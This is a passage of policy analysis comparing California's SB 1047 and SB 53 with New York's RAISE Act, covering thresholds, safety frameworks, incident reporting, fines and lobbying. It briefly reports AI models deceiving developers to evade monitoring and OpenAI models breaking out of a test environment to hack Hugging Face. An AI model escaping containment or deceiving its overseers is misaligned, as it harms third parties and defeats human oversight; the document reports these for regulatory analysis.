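As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes it, the report advised lawmakers to start from "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people already face from tools such as search engines. It recommended that developers disclose the risks they find, the steps they take against them, and why they think a model is safe. The report compared AI companies, which know more about their models than anyone else does, with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes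 cancer.

The group also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It suggested protecting employees who report dangers even when the company has broken no law, as may be the case when a company releases a model against its own safety policy.

Wiener built SB 53 on these recommendations but eventually departed from the report on two points. The group had stressed independent evaluation, but Wiener's amendments of September 5, 2025 deleted the bill's requirement for audits from 2030. The group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company can build an influential and risky model, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The same amendments raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which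 wanted further changes, quoted the report's warning about company size to him.

The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. The committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and did not mention any request from the governor, so it is unclear how much of it was done to secure his signature. Wiener has hinted that the governor mattered. According to Broadband Breakfast, he predicted in February 2026 that audit provisions could return under California's next governor.

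The Senate had passed an earlier, thinner version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8 on September 13, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described the law as having "commonsense guardrails" while also supporting innovation.

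### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, places light duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on those above the revenue threshold.

A large developer must first write and publish a safety plan called a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, and how it reviews those steps before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the protection of model weights, the use of outside evaluators, incident response and internal governance. The state does not set standards for any of this. For example, a company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law does not require it to hire any.

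The company must then comply with the framework it wrote. This is the main difference from a voluntary policy, which a company can break without penalty under SB 53. A company can still change its framework, or even weaken it, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside evaluation. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

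Some risks arise before a powerful model is released, when its developer uses it internally. Large developers must therefore send confidential summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

Developers in both tiers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, because the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. A third category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Only the fourth category requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test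 designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. These employees may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, explains that once an employee suing over retaliation shows that a violation probably took place, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did.

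Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement. A misleading statement is exempt if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the law, but this fine does not apply to them.

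The table compares the two bills.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Kept in part |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol, published with redactions | Framework written to the company's own standards | Weakened |
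| Disclosure at release | Statement to the attorney general within 30 days after release | Public report before or at release | Strengthened |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None | Dropped |
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No rule | Dropped |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Mostly weakened |
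| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on these risks | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, 30 percent for repeats; damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | None | Dropped |
| CalCompute, the public computing cluster | A consortium to plan it | The same, if the legislature funds it | Kept |

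### The test case under SB 53

The invented company has $600 million in revenue, which makes it a large frontier developer under SB 53. It is already required to have a published framework, and when it releases its model in six weeks, it must publish a summary of its biological weapons tests and their results. Under SB 1047, the public might never have seen those results.

The company could still withhold a lot. It might reasonably redact details that would help an attacker, or it might decide that the model offers nothing beyond what is already in libraries. The ban on misleading statements would not apply to that claim if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

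SB 53 does not stop the release. If the company promised in its framework to hold back any model with this ability until certain safeguards work, releasing the model anyway is a violation. The fine is at most $1 million, about a six-hundredth of the company's revenue last year. Under SB 1047, a first violation that did harm could have cost the company $15 million. If the framework contains no such promise, or the company removes it beforehand, the release breaks no rule. The company would have 30 days to publish its reasons for removing the promise, and customers could already be using the model by then.

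The test result is not a reportable incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. SB 53 would protect an employee who ran the test and reported the result to the attorney general, but not an outside contractor who did the same work. If the company had earned only $400 million, it would not have to publish its test results.

### Was it a good exchange?

The case for SB 53 starts from the fact that SB 1047, however strict, was vetoed and so never required any company to test a model or publish a result. SB 53 at least turned policies that companies could abandon at will into obligations. Anthropic argued, in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, that without the law, developers might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete.

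A law in force is also easier to build on. Other states' legislators can copy it, as those in New York and Illinois did with its definitions, and California can amend it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, which suggests he saw some value in it. Wiener wants it to become the national standard.

The opposing view, which one of Wiener's rivals for Congress later took up, is that he gave up the part of SB 1047 that mattered. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, while SB 53 mostly requires them to describe their precautions and follow them. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care," but the findings do not make that care a duty.

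The design may also reward vagueness, because the attorney general can enforce a precise promise in a company's framework much more easily than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Public embarrassment and competition for cautious customers may push companies to be more precise, but SB 53 does little to strengthen a weak framework. Anthropic praised the bill for following the working group's principle of "trust but verify", but without audits, verification is left to the attorney general, employees and anyone who reads the published documents closely.

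These views partly concern different questions. SB 53 is plainly weaker than SB 1047, but after the veto Wiener's alternative to SB 53 was another bill that Newsom would sign. A critic who says Wiener gave away too much would have to show that Newsom would have accepted more, such as the audits starting in 2030 or the $10 million fine, both still in the bill in the summer of 2025. There is little public evidence either way, though Newsom had said he wanted severe consequences for bad actors, which suggests that Wiener could have held out for the larger fine.

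### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Safety frameworks are its most visible product, but the legislature acknowledged in its findings that the largest developers had already published versions voluntarily. With the law in force, outsiders can now accuse a company of breaking the law when it departs from its framework.

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such models against deception and sabotage, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the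 model's safety report. The dispute suggests that enforcement may be hard when the company being judged wrote the rule and can argue about what it meant.

Incident reporting has given the public even less information. The Office of Emergency Services offered only contact details at first, because its official reporting system was not ready. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The office's first annual summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027.

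In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The deception category might apply, but only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI also seems to have seen a gap in the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company later asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security.

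On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and does not mention SB 53. Bonta may also have sued under SB 53, but the reported claims rest on much older and more general law.

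The attorney general is also asking for more than SB 53's fines. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. SB 1047 would have expressly allowed him to seek an injunction against a frontier developer. He now has to argue for one on general grounds, which supports SB 53's critics but also supports Wiener's earlier claim that developers could already be sued.

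### Auditors without a duty to hire them

Audits returned in voluntary form on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed two bills by other Democrats. One of them, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, describes a voluntary system, directed by the Government Operations Agency, for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. These organizations must have relevant expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify the safety standards.

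Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that reviewed SB 53, wrote the other bill, AB 1405. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and, as CIO Dive reports, sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Together the bills address the practical objection that a legislature cannot sensibly require audits before there are qualified people to do them.

An earlier version of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analyzed, was more ambitious. It would have created a new state commission to publish two sets of criteria, one for minimum legal compliance and a higher one for safety. According to McNerney, the signed law gives that supervisory role to the Government Operations Agency instead.

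McNerney says SB 813 carries out one of the main recommendations of Newsom's working group. Participation is voluntary, however, so the invented company could release its model without an audit. Newsom did not oppose all compulsory audits. On September 10 he signed SB 1119, which, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots. But California still lets frontier developers decide whether anyone checks their work on catastrophic risk.

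## A ban on unreasonably risky releases: Alex Bores and the RAISE Act as passed

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have stopped a developer from releasing a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, has no such ban. New York's ban was dropped in later negotiations with Governor Hochul and never took effect.

### From Palantir to the Assembly

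Alex Bores, the bill's lead sponsor in the Assembly, worked mostly in software before he ran for office. He grew up in and around the part of Manhattan he now represents. In an interview with Klein (2026), *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?*, he traced his politics to a labor dispute. His father worked on *Monday Night Football*, and when Disney locked out the union, eight-year-old Bores stood outside a Disney Store with a sign that read "Disney is mean to my dad". He later earned a degree in industrial and labor relations from Cornell in 2013 and a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech in 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores*.

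Between the two degrees he spent more than four years at Palantir, which builds software for combining and searching large bodies of data, much of it for governments. According to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026), he started as a data scientist in November 2014 and was helping to lead the company's federal work by the time he left in March 2019. His projects served the Justice Department, Veterans Affairs and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bores told Klein that the Justice Department contract covered three types of case, which both sides had to agree on. He says he refused when the new Trump appointees asked for civil immigration cases in early 2017.

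Bores says he quit over a different contract, with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Palantir had sold ICE software for trafficking investigations, and he wanted the contract to ban its use for deportations. He says he left once executives made clear they would renew the contract without that ban. The dates fit his account a little awkwardly. City & State points out that Palantir renewed the contract in August 2019, five months after he left, and that the press had reported as early as 2017 that ICE's deportation arm had access to the software. His spokeswoman says he expected the renewal, which is consistent with executives having announced their plans early.

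Bloomberg Law's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) questioned his account more directly. As Klein summarized the story, Bores blamed burnout and travel in his exit interview, and human resources had warned him about sexually explicit comments shortly before he left. Bores denies that he left because of the warning. He says he had begun interviewing for other jobs months earlier, and that human resources dropped the matter after one conversation about a work anecdote he had retold. He also says current Palantir employees have confirmed that he objected to the ICE work. The exit interview notes are not public, so the dispute over his motives remains his word against that of executives he has criticized.

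He next worked for a company that sold anti-money-laundering software to banks. In early 2022 he entered the race for an open Assembly seat in a Manhattan district that runs from Murray Hill to the Upper East Side. Our Town's *Alex Bores Plans to Tackle Politics Like He’s Tackled Tech* (2022) reported that he led the primary field in fundraising and would be the only Democrat with a computer science degree if he won. He took office in January 2023.

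Bores's early technology bills did not concern catastrophic risk. His official biography, the New York State Assembly's *Alex Bores*, credits him with bills that raised the maximum fine on telemarketers, let employees keep the rights to their own inventions, and encouraged state agencies to consider cloud computing. The Assembly also passed his bill for a state study of "smart guns", which fire only for an authorized user. The Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* also lists him as lead sponsor of a separate AI consumer protection act.

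### An engineer's drafting

*New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the RAISE Act as inspired by SB 1047. The differences between the two bills are therefore the best evidence of what Bores's training contributed, though no public record shows who wrote which clause.

The RAISE Act differs from SB 1047 in how it treats distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model can keep much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the training cost, so a threshold based only on computing power would miss it. SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuned models but had no separate rule for distilled ones. The RAISE Act counts a distilled model as a frontier model if the large model was one and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate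 of AI Safety Bill* (2025) notes that developers often make the cheaper versions of their flagship models this way, and that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling ChatGPT.

The bill's first version had no $5 million floor, so a large developer that spent a few hundred dollars distilling somebody else's model would have had to treat the result as a frontier model. Even with the final clause, the act's duties fall only on a "large developer", which must have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company that copied a frontier model for $6 million would therefore have no duties under the act.

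Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers would also have to examine in their testing whether running a model with more computing power makes it more dangerous. Some models solve harder problems when given more time, so a test that uses little computing power can understate what a well-funded attacker could do. The version introduced in March 2025 did not mention this requirement.

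The act also defines computing cost narrowly, as the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices. This excludes failed experiments and private discounts, and makes the figure easier for an outsider to estimate. Outside experts could have suggested all of these clauses, so none of them required an engineer in the legislature. But Bores had less need to refer technical questions to others than Wiener, who had to refer one about open models to the people who do the testing.

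### What the legislature passed

Apart from its rule on distilled models, the act uses SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost. It exempts universities doing academic research. The act aims to prevent "critical harm", which means "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

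These numbers leave out disasters that most people would call catastrophic. When a questioner asked Bores about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers, he answered that existing law handles liability after the fact. The bill was meant to specify the extreme cases that developers must plan for, which required a cutoff.

Before deploying a model, a large developer must write and follow a "safety and security protocol", the act's name for a safety framework. The protocol must describe the company's safeguards, its protections against theft of the model, and its testing procedure in detail, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The company publishes a redacted copy and gives the attorney general and the state's homeland security division a nearly complete one on request. It must also keep its test results, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, until five years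 after it withdraws the model.

Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, the act counts the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt, as long as the theft is demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. It also counts unauthorized use, a critical failure of the company's controls, and a model acting without a user's request. The attorney general can seek an injunction and a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation or $30 million for a later one. Victims get no new right to sue, but they keep their rights under other laws.

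The bill was cut considerably before it passed. In the talk *Frontier Model Safety*, less than two weeks before the June 12 vote, Bores was still describing a yearly audit by a firm chosen by the company. The table compares the text introduced in March, as published by the New York State Senate, with the text that passed.

| Subject | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year, by a third party | None |
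| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None |
| Maximum fine | 5 percent of total computing cost, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Companies training their first covered model | Had to publish a safety plan before training | No duty before training |
| Harm done by a human attacker | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if the developer was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
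| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No release |

According to MultiState, Bores said the whistleblower section was dropped because New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of that conduct. The change to the fines helped the biggest companies most. The maximum first fine was the same in the March and June versions for a developer that had spent $200 million on computing, but it fell from $50 million to $10 million for one that had spent $1 billion.

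### How a release ban works

As passed, the RAISE Act bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment includes the company's own use of the model, except to train, develop or test it or to comply with the law.

The RAISE Act's ban resembles the rule against reckless driving, which a driver can break even if nobody gets hurt. A company violates the ban as soon as it releases an unreasonably risky model, so the attorney general need not wait for a disaster or prove that the model caused one. Liability is more like having to pay after injuring someone. The ban also differs from licensing, which is like needing a license before driving, because a company doesn't need permission to release a model. The company judges the risk first, and the state has to go to court to overturn that judgment.

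Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) said that developers "would be liable" for threats such as cyberattacks, which makes the act sound like a bill about paying for damage. Lawfare described the act more accurately as letting the attorney general enforce "ex ante reasonableness standards", meaning standards that apply before any harm occurs.

Even Bores, one of the bill's authors, described the ban loosely. While the bill awaited Hochul's signature, he wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies must not release models that "their own tests find" would unreasonably risk catastrophe. The bill's text bans a release that would create an unreasonable risk whether or not the company's tests find one, so the attorney general could challenge a model that had passed them all.

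The broader wording is also the better policy. If the ban applied only to dangers a company had found, a company could protect itself by looking less hard. The actual text makes ignorance a weaker defense, and requiring companies to publish a detailed testing procedure lets outsiders point out what they failed to test. The drawback is that a developer that has tested in good faith can't be sure a judge will agree with its conclusion.

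### The test case under the RAISE Act

The hypothetical company exceeds both thresholds regardless of its revenue, and its own tests show that the model gives substantial help toward making a biological weapon.

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude information that is available elsewhere, but the RAISE Act as passed does not. The company could still argue that a model that only repeats what is in libraries does not "materially enable" an attack, though its own finding of substantial help makes that argument hard to maintain. The finding also makes misuse foreseeable, and the harm looks preventable because developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

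If the company can show that the model reliably refuses such requests and that attackers cannot easily get around the refusals, the remaining risk may be reasonable and the company can release the model on schedule. Otherwise the ban applies and the company has to wait. Publishing the result, which is most of what SB 53 requires, would not be enough.

Under the RAISE Act as passed, a company that released an unreasonably risky model could be fined up to $10 million, or one-sixtieth of its revenue last year, before anyone was hurt. SB 1047 would have allowed a larger fine, but only after harm or an imminent threat. An injunction would be more serious than a fine, because it would take the product off the market in New York.

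The attorney general would have to learn of the danger before acting, and the act does little to help with that. The company must publish its testing procedure but only has to keep the results on file. A dangerous result does not count as a safety incident, and the section protecting employees who report such things was removed. New York would have banned the release without ensuring that the state learned of the danger, whereas California's law allowed the release but required the company to publish a summary of the danger.

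### Gounardes, the coalition and the votes

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27, 2025, and twelve colleagues had joined him by June, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. Smith & Moses list two more of his AI bills, on disclosing training data and labeling AI content. According to The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*, he and Bores designed the RAISE Act to avoid SB 1047's mistakes, leaving out the shutdown requirement and liability for models that others later modify.

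Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, also made a simpler public argument for the bill, comparing it to seat belts and airbags in a child's car. His summary lists the safety plans, the incident reports and the penalties, but leaves out the ban. The omission may have been tactical, since a "safety plan" is easier to vote for than a prohibition.

Both chambers passed the bill on June 12. Open States shows that the Assembly took up Gounardes's version in place of Bores's matching one, so the act has a Senate number. *RTFB*, by the AI blogger Zvi, gives the votes by party. Assembly Democrats voted 95 to 0 and Assembly Republicans 24 to 22, for a total of 119 to 22. Senate Democrats voted 37 to 1 and Senate Republicans 21 to 0, for a total of 58 to 1. Both margins were much wider than SB 1047's in the California Assembly. New York's legislators could expect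 the governor to negotiate changes before signing, which probably made a yes vote easier.

Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, reports that the act needed a coalition of 55 organizations, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it, according to Zeff (2025), in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Bores described the opponents to Gioino as a "small subset of Silicon Valley" that wants no regulation of AI at all. That fits some of them, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which has backed other AI safety laws, worried about the effect on smaller companies.

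### The objections and the authors' answers

Bores defends the bill as a way to stop competition from eroding safety testing. In his example, Company A spends six months on safety testing while Company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses customers and cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. He argues that a rule binding both companies removes the reward for shortening tests. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the act sets no minimum testing period and so would slow this race only if companies feared that a court would find their tests inadequate.

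He also argued that the danger was no longer hypothetical. One of his examples was a group of MIT students without science backgrounds who, in under an hour, used chatbots to identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic and ways to acquire them. Producing a virus is much harder than identifying one, so the example is a stronger argument for testing models than for withholding them from release.

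Industry groups said the bill would ruin start-ups. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called it an "eviction notice" for New York's 9,000 AI start-ups. Zvi replied that not one of them would have to do anything, and the $100 million threshold supports his claim. When the bill passed, he thought Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably the only model above 10^26 operations.

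The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned in its *RAISE Act campaign* that companies might move their labs out of the state or end collaborations with New York universities. Bores answered by pointing to the state's cybersecurity rules for financial firms, in force since 2017, and its 2019 data security law. Both require security programs and notice of breaches, and Wall Street stayed in New York. Banks have stronger reasons to stay than AI labs do, so the comparison is weaker than he suggests. A better answer is that the act covers any model operating in the state, so a company that moved its lab to New Jersey would still be covered unless it also gave up its New York customers.

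The ban's vagueness is harder to defend. Project DISCO, a technology industry policy blog, complained that the act gives no criteria for an appropriate safeguard. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk. Strictly, a judge would decide, but a company facing a lawsuit just before a launch might give in before the ruling. Bores answered that AI companies know their best practices better than regulators do. That explains why he didn't write detailed rules, but it still leaves companies without a clear standard for unreasonable risk.

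This uncertainty could be decisive for open-weight models. The AI Alliance argued that open developers cannot foresee or prevent every misuse. The act doesn't quite require them to, because harm by an attacker counts only if it was a foreseeable and probable consequence that the developer could reasonably have prevented. But users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy, so if the invented company planned to publish its weights, it would have great difficulty showing that the remaining risk was reasonable.

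Some opponents wanted to leave AI regulation to Congress. When congressional Republicans proposed in May 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, Bores and Gounardes replied in a joint statement that nobody can declare AI safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade (Gounardes, 2025, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*). Bores has said he would prefer federal standards, but that states must act until Congress does.

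Zvi supported the bill but thought it too weak. He pointed out that a company whose model caused billions of dollars in damage would face the same maximum fine as one that had hurt nobody. The act would leave compensation for such damage to ordinary lawsuits.

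## How Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act passed on June 12, 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not formally receive it until December, as Berman and Oberfield note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). A New York governor can wait months before calling up a bill, and the ten-day period for deciding, which excludes Sundays, starts only then. Hochul called up the RAISE Act on December 8, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

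The wait helped her. In June there was no California law for her to copy, but Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29.

### The redraft

On December 9, Hochul sent the legislature a new text. It replaced the entire act with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government saw the document and described it the same way in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

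*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Lapowsky's article for the newsletter Transformer, gives the fullest account of the redraft. Hochul removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and capped fines at $1 million. She replaced the $100 million computing-cost threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold, and dropped the rule on distilled models, which Bores and Gounardes had written partly with the Chinese company DeepSeek in mind. One of Lapowsky's sources said, "They just let China off the hook," but that is an exaggeration, because the revenue test counts affiliates and could still cover a Chinese conglomerate such as Alibaba.

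The same sources made the better objection that SB 53 already bound the large developers, so a copy of it would mainly let New York's attorney general punish them too. One source saw little difference between signing the redraft and vetoing the bill. A second enforcer is useful if the first is slow to act, but Bores and Gounardes had set out to pass a stronger law than California's.

### Who lobbied the governor

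Both sides raised money for Hochul, who was up for reelection in 2026. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the venture capitalist Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, had recently held fundraisers for her. Conway had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC wanted it to be more like SB 53. On the other side, Bores held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul, according to Lapowsky. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had delayed acting on the bill to raise as much as possible from both sides.

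The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. The super PAC Leading the Future launched its first attack ad against Bores in the same week as the redraft, many months before his congressional primary. One person who had reviewed the redraft told Lapowsky that "the super PAC scared her." Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations do not affect government decisions.

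The timing suggests but doesn't show that the ad or the fundraisers changed her mind. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC, the local lobby, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's redraft went further than the group had asked. She may have been more worried about national donors, or may have wanted a text that another Democratic governor had already signed. The people describing her motives were anonymous and mostly unhappy with what she had done.

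### The deadline and the deal

Legislators at first saw the redraft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Three people familiar with the talks told City & State that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law and that a veto looked likely if Hochul insisted on copying it.

Reports of the deadline differ slightly. Route Fifty gave December 19, which fits a count from Monday, and Lapowsky gave December 20, which fits a count from Tuesday. Dayen put the end of negotiations on December 19 but thought Hochul had until December 31 to sign or veto. A failed negotiation would have hurt both sides. The sponsors would have had to start over, and Hochul would have vetoed a popular AI safety bill just after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws.

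Hochul signed the bill on December 19, after legislative leaders had agreed to a chapter amendment. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what lawmakers recovered. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and a reasonable belief that one had occurred would be enough to start that period. Safety frameworks would have to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A new state office would oversee the law. The final text also includes a $3 million fine for repeat violations, which Hochul's redraft lacked.

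The sponsors won faster reporting with the 72-hour deadline, but the final law covers far fewer events than the original act. The original counted some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, as incidents even if no one had been hurt. The final law uses California's narrower definition, which mostly requires actual harm.

Gounardes told City & State that the result was "the strongest law in the country," and Bores said it proved SB 53 was "merely a first step." Both claims were defensible at the time as comparisons with California's law, but neither man got the release ban or the computing-cost threshold back.

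### The act as passed and as amended

Lawmakers carried out the agreement in Senate Bill 8828, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. The last column of the table compares the final New York law with SB 53.

| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 | Compared with California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably risky models | No release | No rule | Same |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same |
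| Distilled models | Covered if the distillation cost over $5 million | No separate rule | Same |
| Size of the catastrophe | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same |
| Safety plan | Detailed protocol with safeguards against critical harm | Framework that describes "in detail" how the company handles risks | Slightly stricter |
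| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, and 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk | Stricter |
| What counts as an incident | Includes some events that raise the risk of harm | Mostly events that have done harm | Same |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher for repeat violations |
| Registration | None | Every two years | New York only |
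| State office | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules | Stronger |
| Whistleblower protection | None | None | Weaker |

The amendment made the act stricter in some respects. It added registration and the 24-hour notice when lives are at imminent risk, and it lowered the casualty threshold. Bores was once asked about a model that brings down a plane with 87 passengers. That disaster fell below his original threshold but could count under the final text.

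Most of the other text comes from California's SB 53. The final act, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same definition of a frontier model, exclusion for publicly available information, transparency reports and exemption for misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. It also requires the same quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. California lets developers set any other reasonable schedule for these summaries themselves, but New York requires the new office's agreement.

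The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) may matter more than any of the changes in wording. It can make developers report or publish more than the act requires if this would help safety and transparency. For example, it could ask a company what it did after an incident. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend that the legislature make changes. From 2028, DIGIT must also publish a yearly report and recommend any updates to the law.

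Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, a deputy director named Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, little more than three months before enforcement was due to begin. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer and the former head of compliance at an AI security company. The attorney general's office has also started to prepare. In September it publicized an online portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development, and in November it announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

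### Registration before January 2027

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the office's costs. The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

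The statement mostly identifies the company. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires it to list the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and its main owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent, including former owners from the past five years, while a publicly traded one need only list owners of 50 percent or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model's ownership changes.

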